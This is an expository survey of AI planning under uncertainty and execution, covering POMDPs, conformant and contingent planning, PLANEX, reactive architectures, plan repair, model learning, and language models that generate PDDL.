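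All these planners assume that the agent sees the current state. In *conformant* planning, the agent sees nothing, so it needs a sequence of actions that works in every possible case. The standard example has two packages, one of which contains a bomb. Dunking that package in a toilet defuses the bomb, so the agent can dunk both packages and succeed without ever learning which one held it.

To find such a plan, a planner tracks a *belief state*, the set of all states the agent might be in. Each action turns one set into another, and the plan succeeds if every state in the final set satisfies the goal. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states but 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of states, a number with 309 digits.

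Younes and colleagues give a version in which each dunking clogs the toilet with probability 0.05, and the goal includes an unclogged toilet. Dunking one package succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. Dunking both succeeds with probability 0.95², or about 0.90, which is the best any plan can do without sensing. A robot with a reliable bomb detector could dunk only the package containing the bomb and succeed with probability 0.95.

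Acting blindly is especially limiting when actions fail. *Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner* (2011) notes that Probapop, the sole entrant in the 2004 conformant track, attempted only four of the problems and couldn't add a second "pick up" to cover the failure of the first. In the usual blocks model, picking up requires an empty hand, so the second attempt would be invalid whenever the first had worked. Other conformant planners accept a plan if it is likely enough to succeed. *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (Domshlak and Hoffmann, 2007) introduces Probabilistic-FF, which encodes the possible cases as a logical formula and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy it.

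*Contingent* planning adds observations. The plan is a tree that branches wherever the agent learns something. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether the office door is open and can only find out in the corridor. One good plan is to take the parcel along:

```
pick up parcel
drive to corridor
look at door
    if open:    drive to office, put down parcel
    if closed:  put down parcel, open door, pick up parcel,
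                drive to office, put down parcel
```

This takes five actions if the door is open and eight if it is closed. Going to look without the parcel takes seven or eight, respectively. The two approaches were equally good when the door was known to be closed, but now taking the parcel saves two actions if the door turns out to be open. The tree can grow quickly, since ten yes-or-no observations in a row can produce 1,024 branches.

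### Acting on a belief

Real sensors make mistakes, so a single reading may not be enough to tell which branch to follow. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) combines an MDP with such sensors. After each action, the agent receives a signal whose probability depends on the hidden state. The agent keeps a belief that assigns a probability to every state.

Suppose a robot faces two doors. The goal is behind one and a trap is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. A sensor indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. If it indicates the left door twice, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the goal is on the left:

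```
after one reading    0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15)        =  0.85
after two readings   0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15)     ≈  0.97
```

If a third reading indicates the right door, the probability drops back to 0.85. This calculation assumes that the sensor's errors are independent. If the same reflection causes the same error every time, a second reading adds no information.

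The general rule has two steps. The agent first works out where its action may have led, then weights each state by how well it explains the signal *z*:

```
b'(s')  is proportional to  P(z | s', a) · sum over s of P(s' | s, a) · b(s)
```

The belief contains everything the agent needs from its past, so a POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many beliefs. With two doors, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, but with 1,024 states it takes 1,023 numbers.

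Good behaviour can also require looking several steps ahead. Suppose a reading costs 1, opening the wrong door costs 100, and the robot is 85 per cent sure of the left door after one reading. Opening it now has an expected cost of 15. Taking a second reading and then choosing raises the expected cost to 16, because even a contrary reading would only make the doors equally likely and give the robot no reason to switch. A planner that considers only one more reading would open the door immediately. But if the robot can take a third reading whenever the second disagrees with the first, the expected cost falls to about 7.3.

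In practice, planners usually approximate. POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, applies UCT to POMDPs. It represents the belief as a collection of sampled states and starts each simulation from one of them.

### How much harder it gets

For problems described by facts and actions, these are the exact worst-case complexities of deciding whether a solution exists:

| Problem | Complexity |
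|---|---|
| Classical planning | PSPACE-complete |
| Strong policy, agent sees the state | EXPTIME-complete |
| Conformant planning, no probabilities | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Contingent planning, no probabilities | 2-EXPTIME-complete |
| POMDP with no limit on the number of steps: can the agent reach the goal with more than a given probability? | undecidable |

Conformant planning needs exponential memory in the worst case because the planner has to record which states are possible. With 10 unknown facts, one state takes 10 bits, but a set of states takes 1,024 bits. Contingent planning may have to examine a large share of these sets, whose number is doubly exponential in the number of facts.

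Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved the undecidability result in the last row, which holds even if the agent receives no signals. The problem is decidable when the number of steps is fixed, because an algorithm can in principle compare all the policies.

Algorithms exist for some other questions about POMDPs. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between reaching the goal *almost surely*, with probability 1, and *limit-surely*, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. In the two-door example, the robot can reduce its risk of error below any given level by taking enough readings, but never to zero, so it can reach the goal limit-surely but not almost surely. Deciding whether an agent can reach the goal almost surely is EXPTIME-complete in the number of states, while the limit-sure question is undecidable. If the policy may use only a small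 amount of memory, the limit-sure question becomes NP-complete (*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, 2024).

Asadi and colleagues study POMDPs in which every visit to a state has some chance of revealing it beyond doubt. If the sensor at the doors occasionally revealed the state this way, the robot could wait for such a reading and then succeed with probability 1. They prove that in this class the almost-sure and limit-sure questions always have the same answer, and that an algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability to any accuracy in exponential time. This extends work on decidable POMDPs in *Revelations* (2024), but it doesn't cover sensors that are always a little unreliable.

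### Back to classical planning

Despite these results, a classical planner can solve many problems with hidden states after a translation. Héctor Palacios and Héctor Geffner developed one for conformant planning that replaces facts about the world with facts about what the agent knows under each assumption. For the bomb, without the risk of clogging, the actions become:

```
dunk package 1    adds   "defused if the bomb was in package 1"
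dunk package 2    adds   "defused if the bomb was in package 2"
merge             needs  both of these facts
                  adds   "defused"
```

This is an ordinary classical problem with a three-action plan. The agent carries out only the two dunkings, since merging is only a reasoning step. With 10 unknown facts, a complete translation may need 1,024 assumptions. In many benchmarks, however, each precondition or goal depends on only one unknown fact, so 20 assumptions are enough, two for each fact.

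Translations also exist for problems with sensing. In ICAPS's *MPPU proceedings* (2014), Palacios, Albore and Geffner present several translations from contingent to classical planning, and Brafman, Gorohovski and Shani build a POMDP replanner based on contingent planning.

A simpler method is to assume that the world is in one of its possible states, plan for that state, and replan if an observation contradicts the assumption. This works well when a wrong assumption only causes a delay. If the delivery robot wrongly assumes that the office door is open, it sees the closed door from the corridor and can still open it. But at the two doors, if the planner assumes the goal is on the left, its plan doesn't need the sensor, so the robot opens the left door without checking and ends up in the trap half the time.

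## Carrying out a plan when the world does not follow it

A robot can replan only if its software detects that the plan no longer fits the situation. According to lecture notes from Williams College, Shakey's first system carried out plans without monitoring them, and almost every plan of any length failed at some point because the wheels slipped or a measurement was wrong. The 1971 redesign assigned the monitoring to an executive program called PLANEX.

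Fikes and Nilsson recall that the state after an action rarely matched STRIPS's prediction exactly, because the world model was inadequate, the robot moved inaccurately, or both. An exact match was unnecessary, though, since most facts about a situation don't affect the rest of the plan. If a box only has to be in a certain room, it doesn't matter that it stopped a little too far to the left. PLANEX therefore had to identify the facts that the rest of the plan depended on.

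Making a new plan after every action would have avoided many of these problems. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, rejected this as too slow. In their tests, STRIPS took between two and twelve minutes to find plans of four to seven actions.

### The triangle table

Suppose a robot and a parcel are in the mail room, the robot's gripper is empty, and the goal is to have the parcel in the corridor. The plan is to pick up the parcel, drive to the corridor and put the parcel down. PLANEX stored such a plan as a *triangle table*:

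| | True at the start | Added by "pick up" | Added by "drive" | Added by "put down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up | **parcel in mail room, robot in mail room, gripper empty** | | | |
| 2. Drive | **robot in mail room** | holding parcel | | |
| 3. Put down | | **holding parcel** | **robot in corridor** | |
| Goal | | | robot in corridor | **parcel in corridor**, gripper empty |

Each row shows the facts available just before an action, sorted by where they came from. Bold marks the facts that the action in that row, or the goal, needs. A fact disappears from its column once an action deletes it, so "holding parcel" is missing from the last row.

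To start from a given row, the robot needs every bold fact in that row and the rows below it, except those that the remaining actions will add. Fikes and colleagues named this set the *kernel*:

| Continue with | Kernel |
|---|---|
| nothing, goal reached | parcel in corridor |
| put down | holding parcel, robot in corridor |
| drive | robot in mail room, holding parcel |
| pick up | parcel in mail room, robot in mail room, gripper empty |

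After each action, PLANEX checked the kernels from the goal backwards and continued from the first one that was true. If a person carries the parcel into the corridor, the goal's kernel is true and the robot stops. If the parcel slips out of the gripper in the mail room, the robot picks it up again. A monitor that checked only the next action's preconditions would let the robot drive off without the parcel, because driving doesn't require holding anything.

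If no kernel is true, PLANEX calls STRIPS. This happens if the robot ends up in the corridor while the parcel is still in the mail room. STRIPS then only has to add a drive back to the mail room, and the old plan works again. Fikes and colleagues report that such a short detour was typically enough.

PLANEX also replaced the names of particular objects with variables where the plan didn't depend on them. For example, a robot might have to push a box under a window and climb on it to close the window. If a different box is already there, the robot can use that one. If a door on its route is locked, PLANEX may be able to repeat an earlier part of the plan with different rooms and doors to take the robot another way.

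The method keeps to the old plan even when a new one would be shorter, which Fikes and Nilsson justify by assuming that replanning takes a lot of computation. It also assumes that the robot's sensor readings are correct. By these rules alone, a robot with a broken gripper would try to pick up the parcel for ever, because the kernel for picking it up stays true.

### The case against planning

In the 1980s, several researchers argued that the problem was planning itself. Rodney Brooks of MIT objected to the sequence of sensing, updating a world model, planning and acting. The robots he described from 1986 onwards had layers of simple behaviours that all ran at once, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer avoided obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Higher layers could override signals in lower ones, but the robots had no central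 world model. One such robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices. Its hand closed when something came between its fingers, and its arm pulled back once the hand had closed. A person could hand it a can, because neither action depended on how the can had got there.

David Chapman, the developer of TWEAK, also turned away from classical planning. In 1987 he and Philip Agre presented Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi identified bees and blocks by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and chose moves based on those roles. It didn't keep a list of individual bees and blocks. The same rule worked for any bee, without a search through combinations of objects.

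In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, described people using a photocopier with a help system that matched their actions to a stored plan. The system registered little beyond button presses and opened covers, so when users misunderstood an instruction, it often gave further instructions that didn't fit their situation. In her view, plans are resources for action but don't determine it. She compared them to a canoeist's preparations for running rapids. The canoeist studies the route beforehand but responds to the current once on the water, and the plan helps by getting the canoe into a good position to do so.

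The planning researcher Matthew Ginsberg replied in 1989 that storing a rule for every possible situation would usually take far too much space. The delivery job with ten parcels has about 1.5 million states, and each further parcel more than triples the number. But one rule can cover many states, as Pengi's rules did, so the objection applies mainly where the right action depends on many details at once. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon argued in 1993 that Pengi still used representation, because "the bee that is chasing me" is itself a symbol for something in the world.

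The critics were right that much of acting has to be quick and closely tied to sensing, and later planning robots were designed that way. Suchman's view of plans also fits successful plan-execution programs such as PLANEX, which already skipped steps, repeated them and substituted other objects.

The stronger claim, that robots can do without a world model or looking ahead, held up only for some tasks. In 2002 iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, began selling a vacuum cleaner that worked without a map. From 2015 its more expensive models built maps to cover a floor systematically. Looking ahead matters more when mistakes are permanent. If spare tyres are scarce, a driver has to choose a route that has them before getting a flat. A purely reactive driver succeeds only if someone has already worked this out and put it into the rules.

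### Choosing between prepared procedures

Much of the later work combined procedures written in advance with choices made while acting. In James Firby's *reactive action packages*, developed at Yale in the late 1980s, a programmer writes a test for success and several methods for each task. At run time, an interpreter chooses a method that suits the situation, carries it out and applies the test. If the test fails, the interpreter chooses again. For example, a package for opening a door might include trying the handle and, if that fails, fetching the caretaker.

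The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky introduced in 1987, works in a similar way but also responds to events. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2007), in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, describe it together with AgentSpeak, a simpler language based on it. In AgentSpeak, a delivery robot's procedures might look like this:

```
+!deliver(P) : door(open)
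    <- !go_to(P); pick_up(P); !go_to(office); put_down(P).

+!deliver(P) : door(closed)
    <- !go_to(corridor); open_door; !deliver(P).

+battery(low) : true
    <- !go_to(charger); recharge.
```

Each procedure begins with the event that triggers it. The condition after the colon must hold when the system chooses the procedure, and the steps follow the arrow. An exclamation mark indicates a goal, for which the system chooses another procedure when it reaches that step. The third procedure responds to a change in the robot's beliefs.

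The first two are nearly the same as the task-hierarchy planner's methods for this job. But that planner expands the whole task in its model before the robot moves, while PRS chooses each procedure only when it is needed. PRS can therefore respond to recent changes, but it may also start a procedure that leads to a dead end. Vieira and colleagues attribute the appeal of prewritten procedures to the computation that planning requires, which makes it doubtful that a system with tight deadlines can create its own plans.

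PRS is the best-known ancestor of *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are the goals it might pursue, and intentions are the goals and procedures it has committed to. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that commitments save people from reconsidering everything at each moment.

*Behaviour trees*, which spread from video games to robotics, also have a structure fixed in advance. At run time, the software goes through the tree from the top many times a second to decide what the robot should be doing now:

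```
fallback
    parcel in office?
    sequence
        fallback
            door open?
            go to corridor and open door
        fallback
            holding parcel?
            go to parcel and pick it up
        go to office
        put down parcel
```

A fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running. A sequence node tries its branches in order until one fails or is still running. If the robot's sensors detect that someone has closed the door while the robot is on its way to the parcel, the condition "door open?" fails on the next pass and the robot turns back. If the robot is already holding the parcel, it can't open the door, because the tree has no branch for putting the parcel down first.

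Planners can also produce programs of this kind. Fikes and Nilsson mention Nilsson's "teleo-reactive" programs of 1992, which build the kernel tests into the plan, so running the program also monitors it. Other researchers have used planners to construct behaviour trees.

*Three-layer architectures* keep a planner but separate it from faster software. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) describes the usual division. The bottom layer controls motors and recognises objects, the middle layer combines these skills into tasks such as picking something up, and the top layer chooses which tasks to do at run time. The lower layers work out the details of each task and report whether it succeeded. Engineers write the skills and the interfaces between layers in advance. Deep Space 1's software similarly paired a planner with an executive.

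Hofmann argues that this separation often fails. One of his robots needs a camera to grasp a workpiece, and the camera takes time to start. If the middle layer doesn't receive the later steps of the plan, it starts the camera only when the grasp is due, and the robot has to wait. Another robot has to calibrate its arm by moving it, which isn't safe near an obstacle, so it should calibrate before driving to a table. But only the top layer has the information that the robot will need its arm there. Failures can also affect more than one layer. If the robot drops an object and can't pick things up from the floor, the bottom layer can't fix the problem.

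### Repair or replan?

An agent whose plan fails can make a new plan from its current state or change as little of the old one as possible. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that reusing a plan is no easier in the worst case than planning from scratch. Requiring the agent to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make the problem even harder.

Repair often works well in practice. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared replanning with a repair method based on the planner LPG. Repair kept more of the original plan and could also be faster. The paper measured stability by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. By this measure, the two seven-action plans for delivering a parcel through a closed door differ by four, because each has two actions that the other lacks.

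Stability matters when people have approved a plan or other agents rely on it. An accepted travel itinerary is an example. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested three ways of revising itineraries after flights, hotels or attractions became unavailable:

- In *full replanning*, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements and the solver Z3 looks for a new itinerary.
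- *Hierarchical repair*, by the program IPyHOPPER, replaces the smallest task containing the failed action. If that doesn't work, it moves up to a larger task.
- In *local editing*, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items.

The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. IPyHOPPER didn't use one. The share kept covers successful revisions only:

| Method | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
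|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

With one disruption, the number of successes for replanning and hierarchical repair differed by only one in 500 cases, but repair preserved far more of the planned trip. With several disruptions, replanning succeeded more often. IPyHOPPER usually took about two seconds in these harder cases, but it reached its five-minute time limit in 12 of the 200.

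The comparison exaggerates how much of a plan replanning has to change, because Yuan and colleagues' replanner did not try to stay close to the old itinerary. The methods also differed in their search limits and the options they could consider. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) suggests that the type of disruption also matters. After an attraction closed, a planner that started from the old itinerary kept 81 per cent of it, against 35 per cent when it started from scratch. After a budget cut, which can affect every booking, the two approaches gave identical results.

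Repair methods also differ in which repairs they allow. In *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) disrupted plans from three benchmark domains at random points. In one case, a satellite's instrument lost its calibration before it could take a picture. The programs IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer repaired the plan by calibrating the instrument again. Rewrite found no repair, because it requires the whole sequence of actions, including those already carried out, to be one that the domain's methods could have produced. Those methods always follow a calibration with an observation.

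Rewrite was usually the slowest of the three because it rebuilds the whole plan from the beginning, though Zaidins and colleagues warn that nobody had yet tuned it for speed. IPyHOPPER was generally fastest on easier problems, but SHOPFixer, which records how each action depends on earlier ones, did better on harder ones. In the largest planetary rover problem, SHOPFixer repaired every plan, while IPyHOPPER repaired 36 per cent.

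*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing between repairing a plan and replanning. For each option, the rule adds the computation required, any loss in plan quality, and a penalty for each changed action. The option with the lower total is better. Suppose repair takes 1 unit of computation, makes the plan worse by 4 units and changes 2 actions, while replanning takes 2 units of computation, gives the best plan and changes 12 actions. With no penalty for changes, repair totals 5 and replanning totals 2. With a penalty of 0.5 per change, repair totals 6 and replanning totals 8. The totals are equal when the penalty is 0.3.

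In this model, repair is the better choice when damage is limited, and replanning when it is extensive. Damage spreads further when more actions depend on earlier ones. In a chain of 12 actions, where each depends on the one before it, a failure at a random point affects 6.5 actions on average, including the failed one. If the 12 actions instead form four independent chains of three, the average is two. These averages are upper limits, because replacing the failed action may allow the later ones to proceed unchanged.

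The model also implies that as planning takes less computation, the main remaining reason to keep an old plan is that others depend on it. This follows from Tewari's assumptions, and the published experiments Tewari compares it with match it only broadly.

### When to stop thinking

Planning takes time, during which the world can change. In decision theory, further planning is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds the expected loss from the delay. Suppose a robot has a 60-second plan, and five more seconds of planning offer a one-in-ten chance of finding a 40-second plan. The expected saving is two seconds, which is less than the five seconds of planning, so the robot should start. If both plans begin with the same step and the robot can keep planning while it carries out that step, the extra planning adds no delay.

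How often an agent should reconsider its plan can depend on how quickly the world changes. In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider after every step. Bold agents did better in a simulated world that changed slowly, and cautious ones did better when it changed quickly.

Checking how much of the plan a failure has ruined also takes time. Tewari points out that checking is useful only if the result could change the agent's decision. If failures nearly always ruin most of the plan, the agent can replan without checking.

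A robot rarely has a good estimate of how much more planning would help, and computing one also takes time. Many systems therefore use a fixed time limit or an *anytime* planner, which can return the best plan it has found so far whenever the robot has to act.

### Putting acting first

Malik Ghallab, Dana Nau and Paolo Traverso argued in a 2014 position paper that the field should focus on the *actor*, the system that carries out tasks, and treat planning as one of the things it does. An action such as "open the door" is too abstract for a robot to perform directly. The robot has to find the handle, grasp it, turn it, and push or pull, perhaps trying again if its grip slips. Many of these choices depend on what it finds at the door, so it has to keep making decisions at every level of detail while it acts.

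Patra, Mason, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso built a system on this principle, described in *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020). They distinguish *descriptive* models, such as PDDL's preconditions and effects, which specify what an action changes, from *operational* models, which specify how to perform it. Robots often need both, and keeping the two consistent is hard. Their system uses only operational models, written as programs with loops, branches and subtasks.

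The acting engine RAE resembles PRS, but before choosing a method it can call an anytime planner, UPOM. UPOM simulates the candidate methods many times, using a version of the UCT search from probabilistic planning, and returns the one with the best expected result. This gives RAE the look-ahead that PRS lacks. In experiments, UPOM significantly improved both efficiency and robustness, and so did learning from past runs. However, people have to write the methods by hand and supply either a simulator or the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The system also has no explicit model of time.

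Hofmann instead keeps the abstract plan and adds a separate model of the robot's hardware. A program uses this model to work out when to insert steps such as starting the camera. His most general version doesn't scale well, so he also developed a faster one that relies on simplifying assumptions.

Tests of IPyHOPPER provide some evidence for the actor-centred approach. The program, which Nau helped develop, uses an external simulator to predict the effects of actions and resumes from the middle of a task after a failure. Its results in 2025 and 2026 show that this can work well, but the disruptions were simulated, and the travellers in Yuan and colleagues' study had not yet set out.

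Zaidins and colleagues also found signs that planning research had neglected acting. Their test domains came from planning competitions, whose designers had not written them with execution in mind. In one domain, about manufacturing orders, a failed shipment could make the problem unsolvable, so the researchers had to add a "reset" action before any program could recover.

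## Where the planner's model comes from and what it leaves out

Every domain model leaves something out, as the manufacturing domain left out recovery from failed shipments. A valid plan is therefore guaranteed to reach the goal only in the model. If the delivery robot's model has no fact for whether a door is locked, the planner can return a valid plan that the robot can't complete because a locked door blocks its way.

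### The qualification problem

In the delivery job, opening the office door requires the robot to be in the corridor with an empty gripper. A real door may also be locked, jammed or blocked by a box. An engineer can add a precondition for each of these, but the door may still fail to open for another reason, such as the handle coming off. John McCarthy named this the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing everything an action requires. *Circumscription* illustrates it with crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible, and someone can always add another requirement. The frame problem is a separate difficulty that concerns what an action leaves unchanged.

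Listing more preconditions can also make planning impossible, because a planner may use an action only if it can establish all of them. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* discusses a car that won't start if there is a potato in the tail pipe. If "no potato in the tail pipe" were an ordinary precondition, the driver would have to inspect the pipe before every trip. Even then, someone could block the pipe while the driver walked to the front door.

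McCarthy proposed a rule that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. Using circumscription, a further rule of reasoning, a program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If the program later learns that the boat leaks, it withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross, whereas in ordinary logic adding facts never invalidates a conclusion.

This default can fail when one action creates an obstacle for another. In Thielscher's example, a robot that glues a block to the table can no longer move the block. When the logic minimizes abnormal obstacles, it allows two outcomes. Either the gluing works and the block is then stuck, or the gluing fails for no reason and the block stays free. Each outcome contains one abnormality, so it doesn't follow that the robot is able to glue the block at all. Thielscher's solution is to assume away only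 obstacles that have no cause. This rules out the unexplained gluing failure but allows the block to be stuck, because the gluing caused it.

Classical planners use a cruder default, treating the listed preconditions as complete and leaving the executive to handle surprises. This is reasonable if the robot can detect failures and recover from them.

### Writing a model by hand

Engineers have to decide what to represent before they write any PDDL. Alnazer and Georgievski (2023), in *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains*, reviewed 20 studies and sorted the features of real domains into seven groups: objectives, tasks, quantities, determinism, agents, constraints and qualities. Their main example is an office building whose control system must keep energy use below a limit and should, if possible, keep the offices clean. It can brighten a room by raising the blinds or switching on lamps.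 The choice of features also determines whether a classical planner is enough.

Alnazer and Georgievski report that engineers usually design planning models ad hoc, so a model's quality depends mostly on the engineers' skill and tools. The work can be slow even when someone has already described the domain formally, as with the transport domain that SHOP2's developers translated into PDDL.

Some modelling errors are much easier to notice than others because they often leave the planner with no plan. These include a missing action, a missing add effect and too many preconditions. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) took a domain about heating soup and removed the action that starts the microwave. Fast Downward correctly reported that the problem had no solution but didn't identify the missing action.

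If a model instead lacks a precondition, a delete effect or part of the goal, the planner may return a plan that looks fine. In another of Bachner and Gamliel's examples, a robot has to take a beer from the fridge, open it and put it on the table. Fast Downward's seven-step plan leaves the fridge open because the goal doesn't include closing it. With a small reward for a closed fridge, the planner adds an eighth step to close it.

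### Learning actions from examples

A program can also work out an action's preconditions and effects by watching it succeed. Suppose it observes the delivery robot opening the office door twice:

| | Facts before | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First opening | robot in corridor, gripper empty, door closed, light on, parcel in mail room | "door closed" disappears, "door open" appears |
| Second opening | robot in corridor, gripper empty, door closed, light on, parcel in corridor | the same |

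The effects are the differences between the two states. For the preconditions, the program can rule out any fact that was false before a successful opening. This eliminates both positions of the parcel and leaves four candidates, including "light on", which is irrelevant. One successful opening in the dark would rule that out too. Failures can show that a fact is required. If the robot fails with a full gripper when all else is the same, an empty gripper must be a precondition.

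A cautious learner keeps every possible precondition it can't rule out, an approach that Roni Stern and Brendan Juba analysed in 2017. If actions are deterministic and the program observes all the relevant facts, the resulting plans always work. But if the learner has only seen an action performed by day, it keeps daylight as a precondition, and the planner may find no plan at night. An optimistic learner drops the doubtful preconditions, which lets the planner find more plans. Some of these fail, and the learner learns from the failures.

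Noise can make the program discard real preconditions. If a sensor misses a true fact in 5 per cent of readings, the probability that a real precondition is recorded in all 20 successful runs is only 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The program can allow exceptions, for example by keeping any fact recorded in at least 90 per cent of the runs, but then it also tends to keep irrelevant facts that are usually true, such as the fact that a particular light is on.

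Often the program sees the actions but few or none of the states between them. ARMS, which Qiang Yang, Kangheng Wu and Yunfei Jiang published in 2007, looks for preconditions and effects that would explain the example plans. For instance, either the initial state or an earlier action should supply each precondition. ARMS writes such requirements as weighted logical clauses and uses a solver to satisfy as much of the total weight as possible. However, several models may fit the same plans.

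The difficulty is greater if the program has no symbol for a fact that matters. If no sensor detects the lock, the program's data will include identical recorded states in which the door opens on some days and not on others. The program might estimate that turning the handle works three quarters of the time. A planner using that model would have the robot keep trying the handle of a locked door.

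Other programs learn the symbols themselves. Latplan, which Masataro Asai and Alex Fukunaga presented in 2018, trains a neural network to compress each image into a string of bits and reconstruct the image from them. The bits serve as facts, and Latplan learns what actions do from pairs of images taken before and after a move. A classical planner then finds a path from one image to another, for example in a sliding-tile puzzle. But the bits have no names, so a person can't easily check the model, and noise in an image may flip a bit when nothing in the scene has changed.

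George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez started instead from a robot's existing skills, such as opening a cupboard. To judge whether a sequence of skills will work, a planner needs the set of situations in which each skill can start and the set in which it may leave the robot. The robot can learn both sets by trying its skills, and each set becomes a symbol. The symbols therefore cover only distinctions that matter for those skills.

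### When the arm can't reach

Even an accurate set of symbols leaves out most of the geometry. A symbolic plan may begin with "pick up the cup" when a bottle is blocking the arm's way to the cup. *Task and motion planning* combines a symbolic planner with a motion planner, which searches for a collision-free movement of the robot's joints.

In principle, a program could check every movement in advance and give the results to the symbolic planner as facts. With 20 objects, ten ways to grasp each and 50 places to put it down, there are 10,000 combinations. At a tenth of a second each, checking them takes about 17 minutes, and many answers change as soon as the robot moves something. Many systems therefore check only the movements that a candidate plan needs and report failures back to the symbolic planner:

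```
symbolic planner   pick up cup
motion planner     no path found: every grasp tried hits the bottle
new fact           bottle blocks cup
symbolic planner   pick up bottle, put bottle on shelf, pick up cup
motion planner     path found for each action
```

This works only if picking up an object requires that nothing blocks it, and moving the bottle away deletes "bottle blocks cup". If the bottle's new position blocks something else, the loop continues. Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues built such a system around existing classical planners in 2014.

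Motion planners usually try random arm positions and connect those that are free of collisions. If such a planner finds no path before its time limit, a path may still exist. The new fact ruling out that movement can therefore be false, so a well-designed system later retries rejected movements with more time.

A simpler method gives the symbolic planner some of the geometry as numbers. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, used distances between pieces of furniture to plan for a home robot with one gripper. The robot had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner had it stop on the way to the pantry to deal with the can, for a total cost of 22. The language model GPT-4, planning alone, sent the robot to the pantry first and then back for the can, at a cost of 31. The distances helped order the trips, but they don't show whether the arm can reach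 the can.

### Language models that write PDDL

In LLM+P, GPT-4 translated an English description into a PDDL problem file, and Fast Downward found the plan. A person had already written the domain file and one example of a translated problem. On 20 problems from each of seven domains, LLM+P solved 97 of 140 when any valid plan counted, while GPT-4 solved 24 when it wrote the plans itself. Without the example translation, LLM+P solved none. Most failures came from errors in the problem file, such as leaving out which floor tiles were next to each other, which made the problem unsolvable.

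A generated model can be wrong in three ways. It may break the rules of PDDL, an error that a parser detects. It may be valid PDDL but differ from what the user meant, for example by letting the robot open the door while its gripper is full. Or it may match the user's description but still be wrong about the world, for example if the real door sticks.

Newer systems check and repair what the language model writes. *DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to extract only the objects, their relations and the goal, and an ordinary script to turn these into a problem file. If the planner fails, a larger model uses the planner's error messages to repair the file. A person still has to write the domain file.

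Other systems generate the domain as well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used several language-model agents to write and repair both the domain and problem files. The system in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) started from a short description of the domain and the names and parameters of its actions. It checked the generated actions one by one, then ran classical planners on a sample problem. If none found a plan, the agents revised the domain.

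The success rates look similar, but the researchers didn't measure the same thing:

| System | Test | Success | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | eight competition domains | 97.5% | the plan passed a validity check |
| Hua and colleagues | four household domains | 83.5% | the same |
| La Malfa and colleagues, with GPT-5.4 | four PlanBench tasks | 90–100% | a language model judged that the plan matched the reference |
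| Liu, Kong and colleagues | ten competition domains | 95% and 93% (two models) | a planner found a plan in the generated model |

Repair accounts for much of this success. In Hua and colleagues' tests, the first step alone reached 83.8 per cent on the competition domains and 50.9 per cent on the household ones, compared with 71.9 and 20.0 per cent for LLM+P using GPT-4o. Liu, Kong and colleagues' two models reached 53 and 71 per cent when they wrote the domain in a single pass. Even with repair, they reached only 47 and 33 per cent on cocktail mixing, the hardest domain, where the other methods tested solved nothing.

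Using a planner doesn't always help. La Malfa and colleagues found that on the PlanBench tasks, GPT-5.4 did far better with their system than alone, but Gemini-3-flash already solved about 97 per cent of them alone and gained nothing. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Gemini's success rate fell from 76 to 68 per cent with the system. When the language model that judged the plans judged the same results three times, the success rates varied by up to 12 percentage points.

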